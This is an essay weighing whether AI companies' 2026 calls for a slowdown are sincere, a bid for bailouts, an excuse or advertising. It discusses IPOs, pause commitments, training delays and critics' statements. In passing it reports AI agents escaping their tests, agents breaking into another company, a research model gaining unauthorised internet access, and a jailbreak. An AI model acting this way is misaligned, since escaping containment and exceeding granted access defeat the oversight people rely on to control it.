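If the campaign for a slowdown were a bid for a bailout, the company that most needed money would be the most likely to lead it. OpenAI needs money far more than Anthropic does, but Anthropic's Amodei wrote the plan. The companies also had a good opportunity to ask for a rescue in November, when markets looked weak. Amodei instead asked that month for a law that would let the government block a company's products and interrupt its training, which could badly hurt a business short of cash.

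A company that asks for a slowdown because AI is improving too fast also gives politicians a reason to refuse it a bailout. The usual case for subsidizing AI is that the United States has to build faster than China, and Friar's backstop would have paid for more chips.

The measures that critics call bailouts would mostly speed AI up. In *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) say the bill is full of giveaways to the AI sector. Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, had already said in May that after the public rejected the backstop idea, the industry used the Iran war to seek federal money for AI infrastructure (The Capitol Forum, *Transcript of Conference Call*, 2026). He may be right that some of this spending is a hidden subsidy, but none of it requires a slowdown.

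#### Government shares in AI companies

The strongest evidence for the public-money theory is the talk of government ownership. In early June, Trump said the public could have a "partnership" in the AI revolution. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) noted that this put him close to Senator Sanders. Altman then suggested that leading AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a US sovereign fund, according to a Financial Times report covered in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). A few days later, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Anthropic did not seem to have made a similar offer.

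Trump was still considering the idea in the fall, telling TIME, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). The columnist Jim Hightower thinks the talk of sharing AI's profits with the public is a trick (Hightower, 2026, *AI Billionaires Want You to Save Them When They Need a Bailout*).

Whether a government stake is a bailout depends on what the government pays for it. If OpenAI gave the government 5% of its shares, worth about $43 billion at its June valuation of $852 billion, it would receive no cash. If the government bought new shares at the market price, OpenAI would get money on the same terms as from any other investor. The purchase would be a bailout if the government paid more than the shares were worth, or bought them when nobody else would.

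Hightower's suspicion still has some basis, because a government that owns part of a company is more reluctant to let it fail. In August 2025 the Trump administration took about 10% of the struggling chipmaker Intel for roughly $8.9 billion in federal grants, most of which the government had already awarded. Giving the government a 5% stake could be a cheap way for OpenAI to gain a powerful ally. But Altman floated the idea more than two months before he endorsed pacing, and the stake doesn't depend on a slowdown.

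In late October a post on an investment blog said that Amodei wanted the public and the government to have a "stake". *THE BIG AI COMPANIES ARE SETTING THE STAGE* (Mark, 2026) presents this as preparation for the largest taxpayer bailout in the history of technology. The claim is unverified. The post's summary quotes only the word "stake", which could mean shares in a company, a share of the profits or a say in decisions. Without the rest of Amodei's sentence, the quote is not evidence that he asked for a bailout.

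Some conservatives oppose government stakes for a different reason. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that the stakes would give Washington even more power over the economy. That would be true even if the companies were thriving.

### Do they want relief from the race?

A bailout doesn't have to involve a payment. Scherer uses the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as the 2008 rescue of Wall Street, and covert ones, in which the government suspends its usual rules for a company in trouble. His example is the US airlines, which kept struggling after an overt bailout in 2001. Regulators then let them merge, and passengers ended up with higher prices and fewer choices. An antitrust waiver that let struggling AI companies agree to slow down could also be a covert bailout.

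AI companies would have an obvious reason to want a coordinated slowdown, since each could save money without losing customers if they all slowed down together. The best models lose their value within months, so each lab has little time to earn back what it spent on training.

There is good evidence that the race is expensive. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models. The race was also pushing prices down. In June, a column published by Advisor Perspectives (2026) said OpenAI was cutting prices to reduce Anthropic's lead among business customers, and predicted that the cuts would hurt both companies.

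Some customers were trying to spend less as well. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The State of AI, 2026* reports that Microsoft canceled its internal licenses for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Uber limited its employees' AI spending after they used up the year's budget by April. But new customers more than made up for this at Anthropic, where the number of businesses paying over $100,000 a year grew from 950 to 11,900 after September 2025.

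Anthropic's position on joint action also fits the bailout claim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will adopt the rest of its pacing plan only if the whole industry does.

However, a company that sincerely feared an accident might take the same position. It would be more revealing if the companies losing the most money were the keenest on a joint rule, but they aren't. OpenAI would benefit more than Anthropic from lower costs, but at Dreamforce Altman called it dangerous for a company to make slowing down conditional on its rivals doing the same. Anthropic, which was making money, was more insistent on a joint rule. It might have selfish reasons, such as keeping its lead, but desperation probably isn't one.

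Anthropic has also kept adding to its commitments. Tully reports that the company plans to start buying some of its own chips for data centers that other companies run, which takes far more capital than renting them. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need more computing power than it has ordered. A company hoping to escape a spending race would normally try to sign fewer contracts.

#### What a 25% cut would save

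Those contracts limit how much money a slowdown could save. If a joint agreement led Anthropic to use 25% less computing power for research and training, the unused computing would account for about $2.4 billion of spending over six months, at the company's rate in the first half of 2026. Anthropic would save only the part of that spending it could cancel.

| Share of the unused computing that Anthropic must still pay for | Payments for unused computing ($ billion) | Saving over six months ($ billion) |
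|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| All | 2.4 | 0 |

The 70% row is only an illustration, because it uses the non-cancellable share of Anthropic's future contracts, and the non-cancellable share of its research spending in early 2026 may have been different. If the company could choose which contracts to drop, it would start with the ones it could cancel and might save the full $2.4 billion.

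Even those savings would hardly rescue Anthropic. It already had about 50 times as much in cash and short-term investments, and a full year of such savings would equal about 1% of the $441 billion it can't avoid paying.

Anthropic might gain more by using the spare computers to serve customers, because it would have more to sell while paying the same bills. A slowdown could then make its commitments easier to pay for if Amodei is right that businesses have realized only 5 to 10% of the value of existing models, or harder if customers lose interest when the models stop improving quickly.

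OpenAI could save more, but a slowdown alone would not have fixed its finances either. Even if it had cut all its costs by a quarter in 2025, not just its training costs, it would have saved $8.5 billion and still had an operating loss of about $12.4 billion.

A company that mainly wanted to get out of its contracts might prefer the government to order a complete halt, because commercial contracts sometimes excuse a customer when a new law makes the deal impossible to carry out. The labs would find it hard to argue this under Amodei's plan, since they would keep training and could still use every computer they rent. A general pause would give them a slightly better case, but Amodei rejects one.

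### Do they want an excuse?

Investors expect these companies to earn far more than they do now. Fortune (2026) calculated that a business worth $2 trillion would need annual profits of $59 billion to $79 billion at the price-to-earnings ratios of other large technology companies in August. Tully put Anthropic's expected value at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion when it filed its prospectus. Even before interest, taxes and stock-based pay, its profit in the first half of 2026 was equivalent to only about $3.2 billion a year.

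An executive who expects to miss such a target has a reason to talk about safety. "We held back because our technology is so powerful" sounds much better than "customers didn't want it". Investors might then keep their shares and wait.

Howell's best evidence for this is OpenAI's decision in September to delay going public. Altman said that, given everything happening in safety, it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". Within days, the Financial Times published the forecast that OpenAI would run out of cash. A company with losses that large might well prefer not to publish a prospectus, and safety was a respectable reason to wait.

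But the safety problems were real. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company in July, and lawsuits were foreseeable. Both reasons probably influenced the decision, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each one mattered. By delaying, OpenAI also gave up a chance to raise money, which would hurt a company that expected to run out.

The theory doesn't fit Anthropic well. Amodei called for a slowdown after the best quarter in the company's history, when it had no disappointing results to explain. Mowshowitz says growth slowed in the third quarter, though he thinks it has probably picked up again. Executives may have known about the slower growth by September 12, but the company had grown fourteenfold in a year, so its growth was going to slow at some point. Investors would hardly need a warning about extinction to understand that.

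The prospectus is even stronger evidence against the bailout claim. A company that wanted to use safety as an excuse would feature it prominently in the document where it tells investors what might go wrong. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned extinction only briefly and played down how much it was willing to sacrifice for safety. He says the company described recursive self-improvement as central to its business and told investors that it would lose to its rivals without this. It openly warned that growth would slow, that it might have to cut its prices and that it had to expand quickly to pay for its computing contracts.

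Anthropic gave investors a milder message than its chief executive gave the public, which should worry people who hope the company will put safety first. But the excuse theory predicts nearly the opposite.

Talk of a slowdown was also not an obvious way to reassure investors, who worried in November that the Democrats' election victory would slow data center construction. But Howell overstates the effect on investment when he says nobody will invest in an industry that admits to such dangers. Anthropic's expected value roughly doubled between June and late October, even though Amodei published his most alarming essay during that period.

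### Which version fits the evidence

There is almost no evidence that the slowdown is a way to get public money. OpenAI has sought federal help with its costs and might do so again if it runs out of cash, but its requests were separate from the slowdown, and most of them were aimed at speeding up AI development.

The excuse theory has moderate support as part of the reason OpenAI delayed its share sale, but very little support as the reason Amodei, whose company had much less to hide, started the campaign.

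Of the suggested motives, relief from the race has the most support, though the evidence mainly shows that the companies would benefit from it. They spend enormous sums to keep up with one another, and a common rule could reduce the need to. Their executives have probably thought of this. But the evidence that they asked for a slowdown for this reason is weak, because the company in better financial health pushed harder for one and kept ordering computers.

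The accusation would be more convincing if Anthropic asked for help with its computing contracts in the same bill that limits training, or if the labs agreed on a slowdown and used the savings to pay down debt without expanding safety research. If OpenAI backed a pause just before it ran out of money, people would also have good reason to doubt its motives.

### If an AI company fails

An AI company could still need a bailout, whatever its executives intended. Scherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, published by the Open Markets Institute in May, argues that policymakers should decide in advance to refuse one. He doubts that large language models will ever earn back what companies are spending on them. Anthropic's growth since then makes that look too pessimistic, but his case against bailouts doesn't depend on that doubt. He points out that railroads transformed the American economy,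 but investors still built too many of them, which led to a long depression in the 1870s.

Scherer mainly argues that technology companies are different from banks. Banks hold the money that people use to pay their bills, and they lend small businesses the money to pay their staff. If banks all stop lending at once, the rest of the economy stalls. No technology company plays that role, so he thinks even Nvidia or Apple could go through ordinary bankruptcy.

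He would protect the financial system separately. Many insurers and pension funds have invested in private credit funds, which lend money outside the banking system and have put a lot of it into data centers. If those funds started to fail, regulators could use the powers Congress gave them after 2008 to wind down important financial institutions in an orderly way.

If that proved too slow, Scherer suggests "speed bankruptcy", which he says the economist Joseph Stiglitz and some libertarians support. If a company owed its bondholders $100 billion but was worth only $60 billion, its shareholders would lose everything overnight and the bondholders would become the new owners. The bondholders would lose $40 billion, but the company could keep operating without that debt, and taxpayers would pay nothing.

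He would spend any public money on people further from the bubble. Households, for instance, might face higher electricity bills if data centers closed, to cover the power lines and plants that electricity companies have built for those centers. In *The AI bubble could burst*, a later article for The Boston Globe, Scherer and a co-author asked regulators to strengthen financial safeguards, require more transparency and promise no AI bailouts.

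A promise of no bailout is most useful before a crisis, because lenders who expect a rescue will lend too cheaply. It is also easy to break. Sacks said in 2025 that there would be no bailout, but a president facing a crash might decide differently.

Scherer also says little about what would happen to a dangerous model under his plan. He titled another article *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*. Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, partly to protect its mission. But speed bankruptcy could put bondholders in charge of a frontier model overnight, and bondholders who had just lost billions might care much less about safety than about getting their money back. A government that took the extinction warnings seriously would need to attach conditions to the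 bankruptcy, such as outside evaluators who stay in place when the owners change.

Schneier and Sanders propose public ownership instead. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic make useful products but may never be profitable, partly because Chinese and open-source developers give away similar models. Under the proposal, the government would take over the labs if investors abandoned them.

They would split each lab in two. The part that develops models would become something like the national laboratories that work on nuclear power, with Congress overseeing it. The part that runs the computers would operate like a water or electricity company, with strict rules on its prices. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

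Schneier and Sanders reject a "golden parachute" for executives or investors, and would pay researchers on the same scale as other government employees. If the government took over the companies only after their shares had become worthless, it would rescue the technology but not its owners. Buying the companies at a generous price to prevent a crash would be much closer to an ordinary bailout.

Public ownership could also slow the race. Schneier and Sanders complain that the labs keep duplicating one another's enormous training runs to impress investors. A public lab could decide how much to train based on the net benefit to society, and it wouldn't need an antitrust waiver to do so. But Google, Meta and xAI would still compete with it, and the president would have much more direct control over a powerful technology. Several readers of Schneier's site objected that they did not trust the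 current administration with it.

The pay rule may be the hardest part to carry out. Schneier and Sanders accept that some researchers would leave for private labs if those labs could still pay much more. The government would then own the models, but many of the people who understood them, including those working on alignment, might work at Google.

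## Whether the warnings are advertising, and whether the companies act on them

A warning that a product might kill everyone also implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, and critics who call the AI companies' warnings advertising think the companies intend that effect. Most companies have to pay for attention and then persuade people that their product works. Jacob Coxon's posts about leaving Anthropic reached an enormous audience for free, and anyone they frightened must have thought that AI could become very powerful. The disaster he described was in the future, so it gave customers no immediate reason to cancel their subscriptions.

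The critics already had an example in Anthropic's Mythos models. In the spring the company announced that the models were very good at finding security flaws in software, and at first it let only selected organizations use them. Mike Masnick of Techdirt wrote that this was either "the greatest marketing hype ever or an appropriate level of caution", and more likely something in between. People in the industry had told him the tool was useful but not magical.

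### The share offerings

A company about to sell shares has more to gain than most from looking powerful. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to go public and boasting of a $30 trillion total addressable market, meaning the revenue available if every possible customer bought its product. That is about a quarter of what the world economy produces in a year, and it makes sense only if AI can do a large share of the world's paid work. People who fear losing control of AI are imagining systems at least that capable, so anyone who dismisses the warnings as hype should be just as doubtful about the market estimate.

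Karpf accepts that Amodei is worried, but "not worried enough to delay going public".

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on November 18, above its proposed range. The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, a figure that Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) attributes to CNBC. The company raised $81.3 billion, passing the record $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 the next day, even though US share indexes hit seven-month lows.

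The warnings did not prevent a very successful sale, but it is much harder to tell whether they helped. When Anthropic filed its prospectus in October, Tully had put its expected value at $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion. The final price was below that range, though AI shares had fallen in the meantime.

Anthropic's shares were not yet trading when it issued its warnings in September, so there was no share price to measure investors' reaction. Investors in other technology companies showed little alarm. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite reached a record in October, a few weeks after Coxon resigned. By November 5 it was about 12% below that record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, but Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and the midterm elections.

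Anthropic's shares dipped below $83 in late November. On November 30, Amodei announced a delay to the company's next model and asked for a law that could block its products, and the shares rose about 8% in early trading to $98.85, according to Reuters figures that Parekh cites. Investors may have liked the publicity, or they may have decided that the delay was too short to matter. One morning's trading isn't enough evidence to tell which.

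OpenAI postponed its share sale in September and gave safety as a reason. This counts against the claim that the warnings are advertising, because a company would not normally postpone a sale it was promoting. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, noted that Amodei's essay shifted discussion that weekend from the coming share offerings to the dangers of AI.

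### What a warning can cost

Frightening people about a product is a risky way to sell it, because the company's statements can be used against it in court. The nonprofits that sued five AI companies in November cited warnings from the companies' leaders as evidence, and the subscribers who sued in September based their complaint on the executives' public remarks about slowing down.

Governments also pay attention to these warnings, so a company that compares its product to a weapon should expect the government to treat it as one. Masnick writes that a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, led to June's export controls on Anthropic's models, and that Amazon, one of the company's biggest investors, had tipped off the government. Officials might have acted anyway, but Anthropic had spent two months explaining how dangerous models like these could be. Fortune reported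 that officials also restricted GPT-5.6 after finding similar abilities in it.

The advertising claim also fits some warnings much better than others. A company's warning that its model is alarmingly good at finding security flaws is close to a sales pitch, since banks and governments would like to find those flaws first. Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence is a poor sales pitch. Businesses that let an AI agent into their files want it to do what they ask, and he was admitting that his company doesn't know how to guarantee this for the systems it is trying to build.

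A better version of the accusation is that Anthropic is advertising its own responsibility rather than its models' power. In his November essay, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He says he has seen something similar with customers. By his own account, then, a reputation for safety helps Anthropic compete for staff and sales.

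Anthropic can benefit from its reputation for being careful and still have earned it. But the benefit gives the company a reason to exaggerate how careful it is, so its conduct deserves more attention than its essays.

### Was Coxon's resignation a planned campaign?

Strom, the conservative blogger who thinks AI companies are leading the AI panic, says there was an "obviously professional PR campaign" around Coxon's resignation, whether or not anyone staged it. He finds it suspicious that a mid-level employee with hardly any followers on X became a national story by repeating what many better-known people had said, and that his posts took off after AI executives promoted them. The Wall Street Journal also had the story before Coxon posted anything, and Gizmodo confirms that he gave the newspaper an exclusive.

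More evidence for a campaign appeared on September 24. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*, copied a post by the news site Pirate Wires to the conservative forum Free Republic. Unnamed sources had told Pirate Wires that DEY., a public relations firm that represents many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking Coxon's interviews, although Coxon had insisted he was not working with any outside organization. One source also said the firm had booked Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in advance for interviews that coincided with Coxon's announcement.

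If the sources are right, someone other than Coxon knew what was coming and prepared for it. His denial might still have been true when he made it, since a person who suddenly gets hundreds of interview requests might well hire help. Soares's bookings are harder to explain that way, but only one anonymous source described them.

The Pirate Wires report is evidence of a possible campaign by the labs' opponents. Even if all of it is true, it doesn't support Strom's theory that AI companies ran the campaign. Soares wants to stop the companies from building superintelligence, and in November he signed a statement calling Anthropic unsafe. A firm working for people like him has no obvious reason to promote Anthropic's shares.

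Coxon doesn't seem to have had a financial motive either. He resigned two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested (become his to keep), according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and said he had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

Coxon's posts could have spread without a conspiracy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that people had been giving similar warnings for years. But AI agents had recently been escaping from their tests, and Coxon said the timing was a major reason people were frightened, according to Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren’t Serious About Slowing Down*. Hubinger's reply, with its estimate of more than 10%, drew more attention to the story.

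Shultz's criticism is more useful than Strom's. He found Coxon's interviews underwhelming because Coxon had apparently worked at Anthropic for only a few months and offered little hard evidence of what he had seen there. That is a good reason not to treat Coxon as an authority on the company. But Hubinger and Samuel Marks, under their own names, confirmed Coxon's claim about what AI researchers believe, so that claim doesn't depend on him.

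### Why a worried company might not stop

Steven Sinofsky complained that the signers of the July letter "could just stop", which is a criticism of what the companies do rather than how they publicize it. An engineer who signed can't stop OpenAI, but The Next Web pointed out that the signers included chief executives who set the pace of development.

Economists call a statement cheap talk if an insincere person can make it as easily as a sincere one. "We are very worried about AI" is cheap talk when the company saying it carries on as before. A costly signal is an action that an insincere person would not take. Coxon's resignation was one, at least if he is right about the equity he gave up. Sinofsky is in effect asking the companies for a costly signal. If they really fear extinction, what they would lose by stopping looks small by comparison.

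The usual reply is that stopping alone would not make anyone safer. When StanislavKrym posted the November announcement to the forum LessWrong (*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026), a reader called RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic with rough numbers. If Anthropic thinks there is an 80% chance that things go well when it builds powerful AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when a competitor does, then stopping alone is a bad bet, even for people who find a 20% risk of disaster appalling.

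That argument leaves out the possibility that other companies would follow. Suppose the chance of things going well would rise to 95% if all of them slowed down. With RogerDearnaley's numbers, Anthropic should then stop if it is at least 57% sure that its example would persuade the rest, because 0.57 × 95% + 0.43 × 60% comes to about 80%. That threshold depends heavily on how much worse Anthropic thinks its rivals are.

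| Chance things go well if a rival builds powerful AI instead | How likely rivals must be to follow before stopping alone is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 60% | 57% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 75% | 25% |
| 80% (no worse than Anthropic) | Any chance at all |

The percentages are invented, but they show when Sinofsky is right. A company that is no safer than its competitors would not make the world less safe by stopping, and it might persuade another company to stop. Only a company that is much safer than the others has a good excuse to continue, but every company can believe that about itself. If OpenAI's leaders think OpenAI is the careful one, both labs will race, each believing it is protecting the world from the other.

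Amodei has a related reason for staying in front. In his "Race to the Top" strategy, Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible, and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He says this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He also admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. A lab that stopped would lose much of its influence over other companies. But the same reasoning could justify almost any amount of speed, since a bigger lead always brings more influence.

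#### Promises that depend on other companies

A conditional commitment is a promise to do something if others do it too. It lets a company offer to slow down without the risk of doing so alone. But the promise doesn't bind the company if the condition is so vague that nobody can say when the company has to act.

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, sets a clearer condition, which is that companies pause when a model fails a safety test. In the weakest of its four versions, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure keeps companies to it. Even then, outsiders could see that a model had failed and that the company had carried on.

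By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would carry out most of its pacing plan only if the whole industry joined in. That might never happen, because Meta opposes a common slowdown. A promise to pause for, say, three months as soon as OpenAI and Google signed the same promise would be much easier to test, and it would put pressure on both companies to respond.

OpenAI's position has changed. In June it argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September, Altman told an audience that each company had to make its systems safe whatever the others did.

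### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic used to have something close to the unilateral promise that Sinofsky wants. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing the Center for AI Safety's announcement, that in February 2026 the company removed its unilateral commitments to pause.

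Dropping the promise is consistent with believing that a pause works only if everyone joins. But a promise to stop is valuable mainly because it still applies when a company has more to lose by stopping, and Anthropic withdrew this one as its models were becoming much more capable. Dropping it also makes it harder to rely on Amodei's assurance in November that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, because the company can drop that assurance too, even if he means it.

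Since September, Anthropic has moved in the other direction. It promised embedded evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei says it has begun working with the evaluators. This costs little money, but it could embarrass Anthropic if they found something. The writer SE Gyges, whom Karpf quotes, doubts that METR is a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and "no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". Access that Anthropic can revoke is a weaker signal than access required by law.

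In November the company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse. The pause is probably its most expensive step, because it earns nothing from models that customers can't use. But another government ban like the one in June would be expensive too, so a company that cared only about money might also have paused releases.

#### The six-week delay

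Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would delay training further if necessary, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

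He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, releasing its next model six weeks late would halve that lead. But one LessWrong reader asked whether the company had just finished pretraining a model and would have spent the next six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't check this. Another reader answered that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would probably say so publicly, which is reasonable to expect of Anthropic's staff after September.

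A genuine delay can still do very little to slow AI down. Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's modeling, Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's staff can spend the six weeks running experiments and finding better training methods, so the new model starts late but benefits from what they have learned.

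The estimate measures only time. If the company uses the six weeks to make its model weights harder to steal, that protection is worth having even if dangerous AI is delayed by only two or three days. But that delay is far shorter than the "extra year or two" for alignment research that Amodei hoped for in September.

#### The 14-day wait

Until a law imposes the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposed, Anthropic will keep each new frontier model out of capabilities research for 14 days, as an experiment. The difference is a rough measure of how much longer the company is willing to wait if its rivals have to wait too.

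Two groups have estimated how much difference such waits would make. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so its estimates are not an independent check on Lifland's.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
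| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
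| 60–90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

The delays to superintelligence are longer than a single wait because a lab has to wait again for each new model. But Gould and Bostock conclude that even the 60-day wait would not provide the extra year or two, because researchers already have a model that is only slightly worse than the new one.

In September, Olle Häggström compared the world to a car doing 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to about 50. In the scathing *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability once self-improvement takes off, so a 14-day wait for each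 would total twelve weeks.

Lifland is more positive about the wait, calling it "non-negligible" and a good way to practice. A lab that has never kept its best model from its own researchers will probably find loopholes and missing rules in the first few days, and it is better to find them before a law depends on such restrictions.

### What OpenAI has done

OpenAI has paused training, though each time after something had gone wrong. In July, Altman said that the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios. On August 18, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*.

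OpenAI made a longer list of changes after the next pause. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

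These pauses are weak evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that seemed to be working, because stopping after something goes wrong is the minimum a company should do. They are better evidence that a company can stop at all. OpenAI halted its most important work for eleven days without any competitor promising to do the same, and released a new flagship model in mid-November.

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, says that companies are under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That is true, and it doesn't rule out short pauses. A leading lab that pauses for a few weeks loses only part of its lead. Neither company has shown that it would give up its whole lead for safety, which a pause long enough to solve alignment might require.

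### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety and a large group of scientists, lawyers and technology figures attacked the company's reputation in *The MisAnthropic Statement* (2026). The statement says Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" and uses its safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

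The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) contrasts the company's branding with what it calls a reckless attempt to build self-improving AI. Constantin lists its charges: that Anthropic presents recursive self-improvement to investors as a core advantage while warning everybody else about it, that it dropped its commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

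There is evidence for all three charges. Mowshowitz found that the prospectus described recursive self-improvement as central to Anthropic's business. The draft bill that leaked in October would have weakened state safety laws, though Anthropic has also backed several of those laws. The first charge is the most damaging because Anthropic could not easily explain it as a mistake.

The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Soares also signed, as did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

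A group this varied can agree that Anthropic is a hypocrite without agreeing on what the company should do. Soares presumably wants it to act on its warnings, while Verdon would probably rather it stopped giving them. The statement therefore doesn't show whether the warnings are true. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said the signers "disagree on almost everything" but all recognize the danger of a company that thinks its own dominance is for the greater good. That is a fair worry about the Race to the Top, which gives Anthropic a moral reason to want to win.

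Amodei's essay twelve days later reads partly as a reply. He wrote that Anthropic had made many mistakes in balancing safety against speed, but that its record supported the strategy, and that it had often given up revenue or a large part of its lead for its mission. The voluntary delays in the same essay are a better reply than his claims about Anthropic's record. They don't rebut the charge about investors, because a company that waits 14 days before using each model to improve the next still plans to use the model that way.

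Some signers have business interests in the dispute. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's. Nvidia had just bought Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to Shultz. Igor Babuschkin runs another AI company. Their interests don't make the February policy change any less real, just as Amodei's don't make the danger he describes any less real.

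### Motive and truth

AI companies may have a commercial reason to warn that AI could cause human extinction, just as a burglar alarm salesman has a reason to say that your back door is easy to force. That motive is a reason to check the warnings against the evidence, as you would check the salesman's claim by looking at the door, but it doesn't affect whether they are true.

A bad motive can make a warning useless as evidence without making it false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI seriously threatens human survival, and then hears an executive warn that it does. If executives would give that warning 90% of the time when the threat was real, and 80% of the time when it wasn't because the warning helps sell shares, the reader should move from 10% to about 11%. If executives lost money by giving the warning, and would still give it 90% of the time when the threat was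 real but only 20% of the time when it wasn't, the reader should move to about 33%. The more an executive gains from the warning, the less it should change the reader's mind. It should lower the reader's estimate only if executives are more likely to give the warning when there is no threat than when there is one.

Critics of the companies often miss that showing Amodei profits from fear removes only one reason to be afraid. The attack on Hugging Face happened, and outside investigators examined it. Officials at Britain's AI Security Institute, who have no shares in the companies to sell, are also worried.

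Motive matters most when people have to take the speaker's word. Nobody outside Anthropic can test a model it hasn't released, so its claims about such a model deserve suspicion, whether it calls the model frightening or safe. An executive's estimate of the chance of extinction deserves little weight for the same reason. That includes Jensen Huang's estimate of 0%, which is at least as convenient for a company that sells chips.

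People should also be more suspicious of proposed solutions than of the warnings themselves. Amodei could be right about the danger and still, without meaning to, prefer rules that suit Anthropic. But an admission is more credible when it hurts the speaker, and the best example from September is Hubinger's remark that his own company has no plan for superintelligence.

The claim that Anthropic is much safer than its rivals deserves the most distrust. It attracts staff and customers, it is the company's main excuse for not stopping development alone, and outsiders have almost no way to check it. Evaluators with the same access to every frontier lab could compare the labs and publish the results, whether or not they supported the claim.
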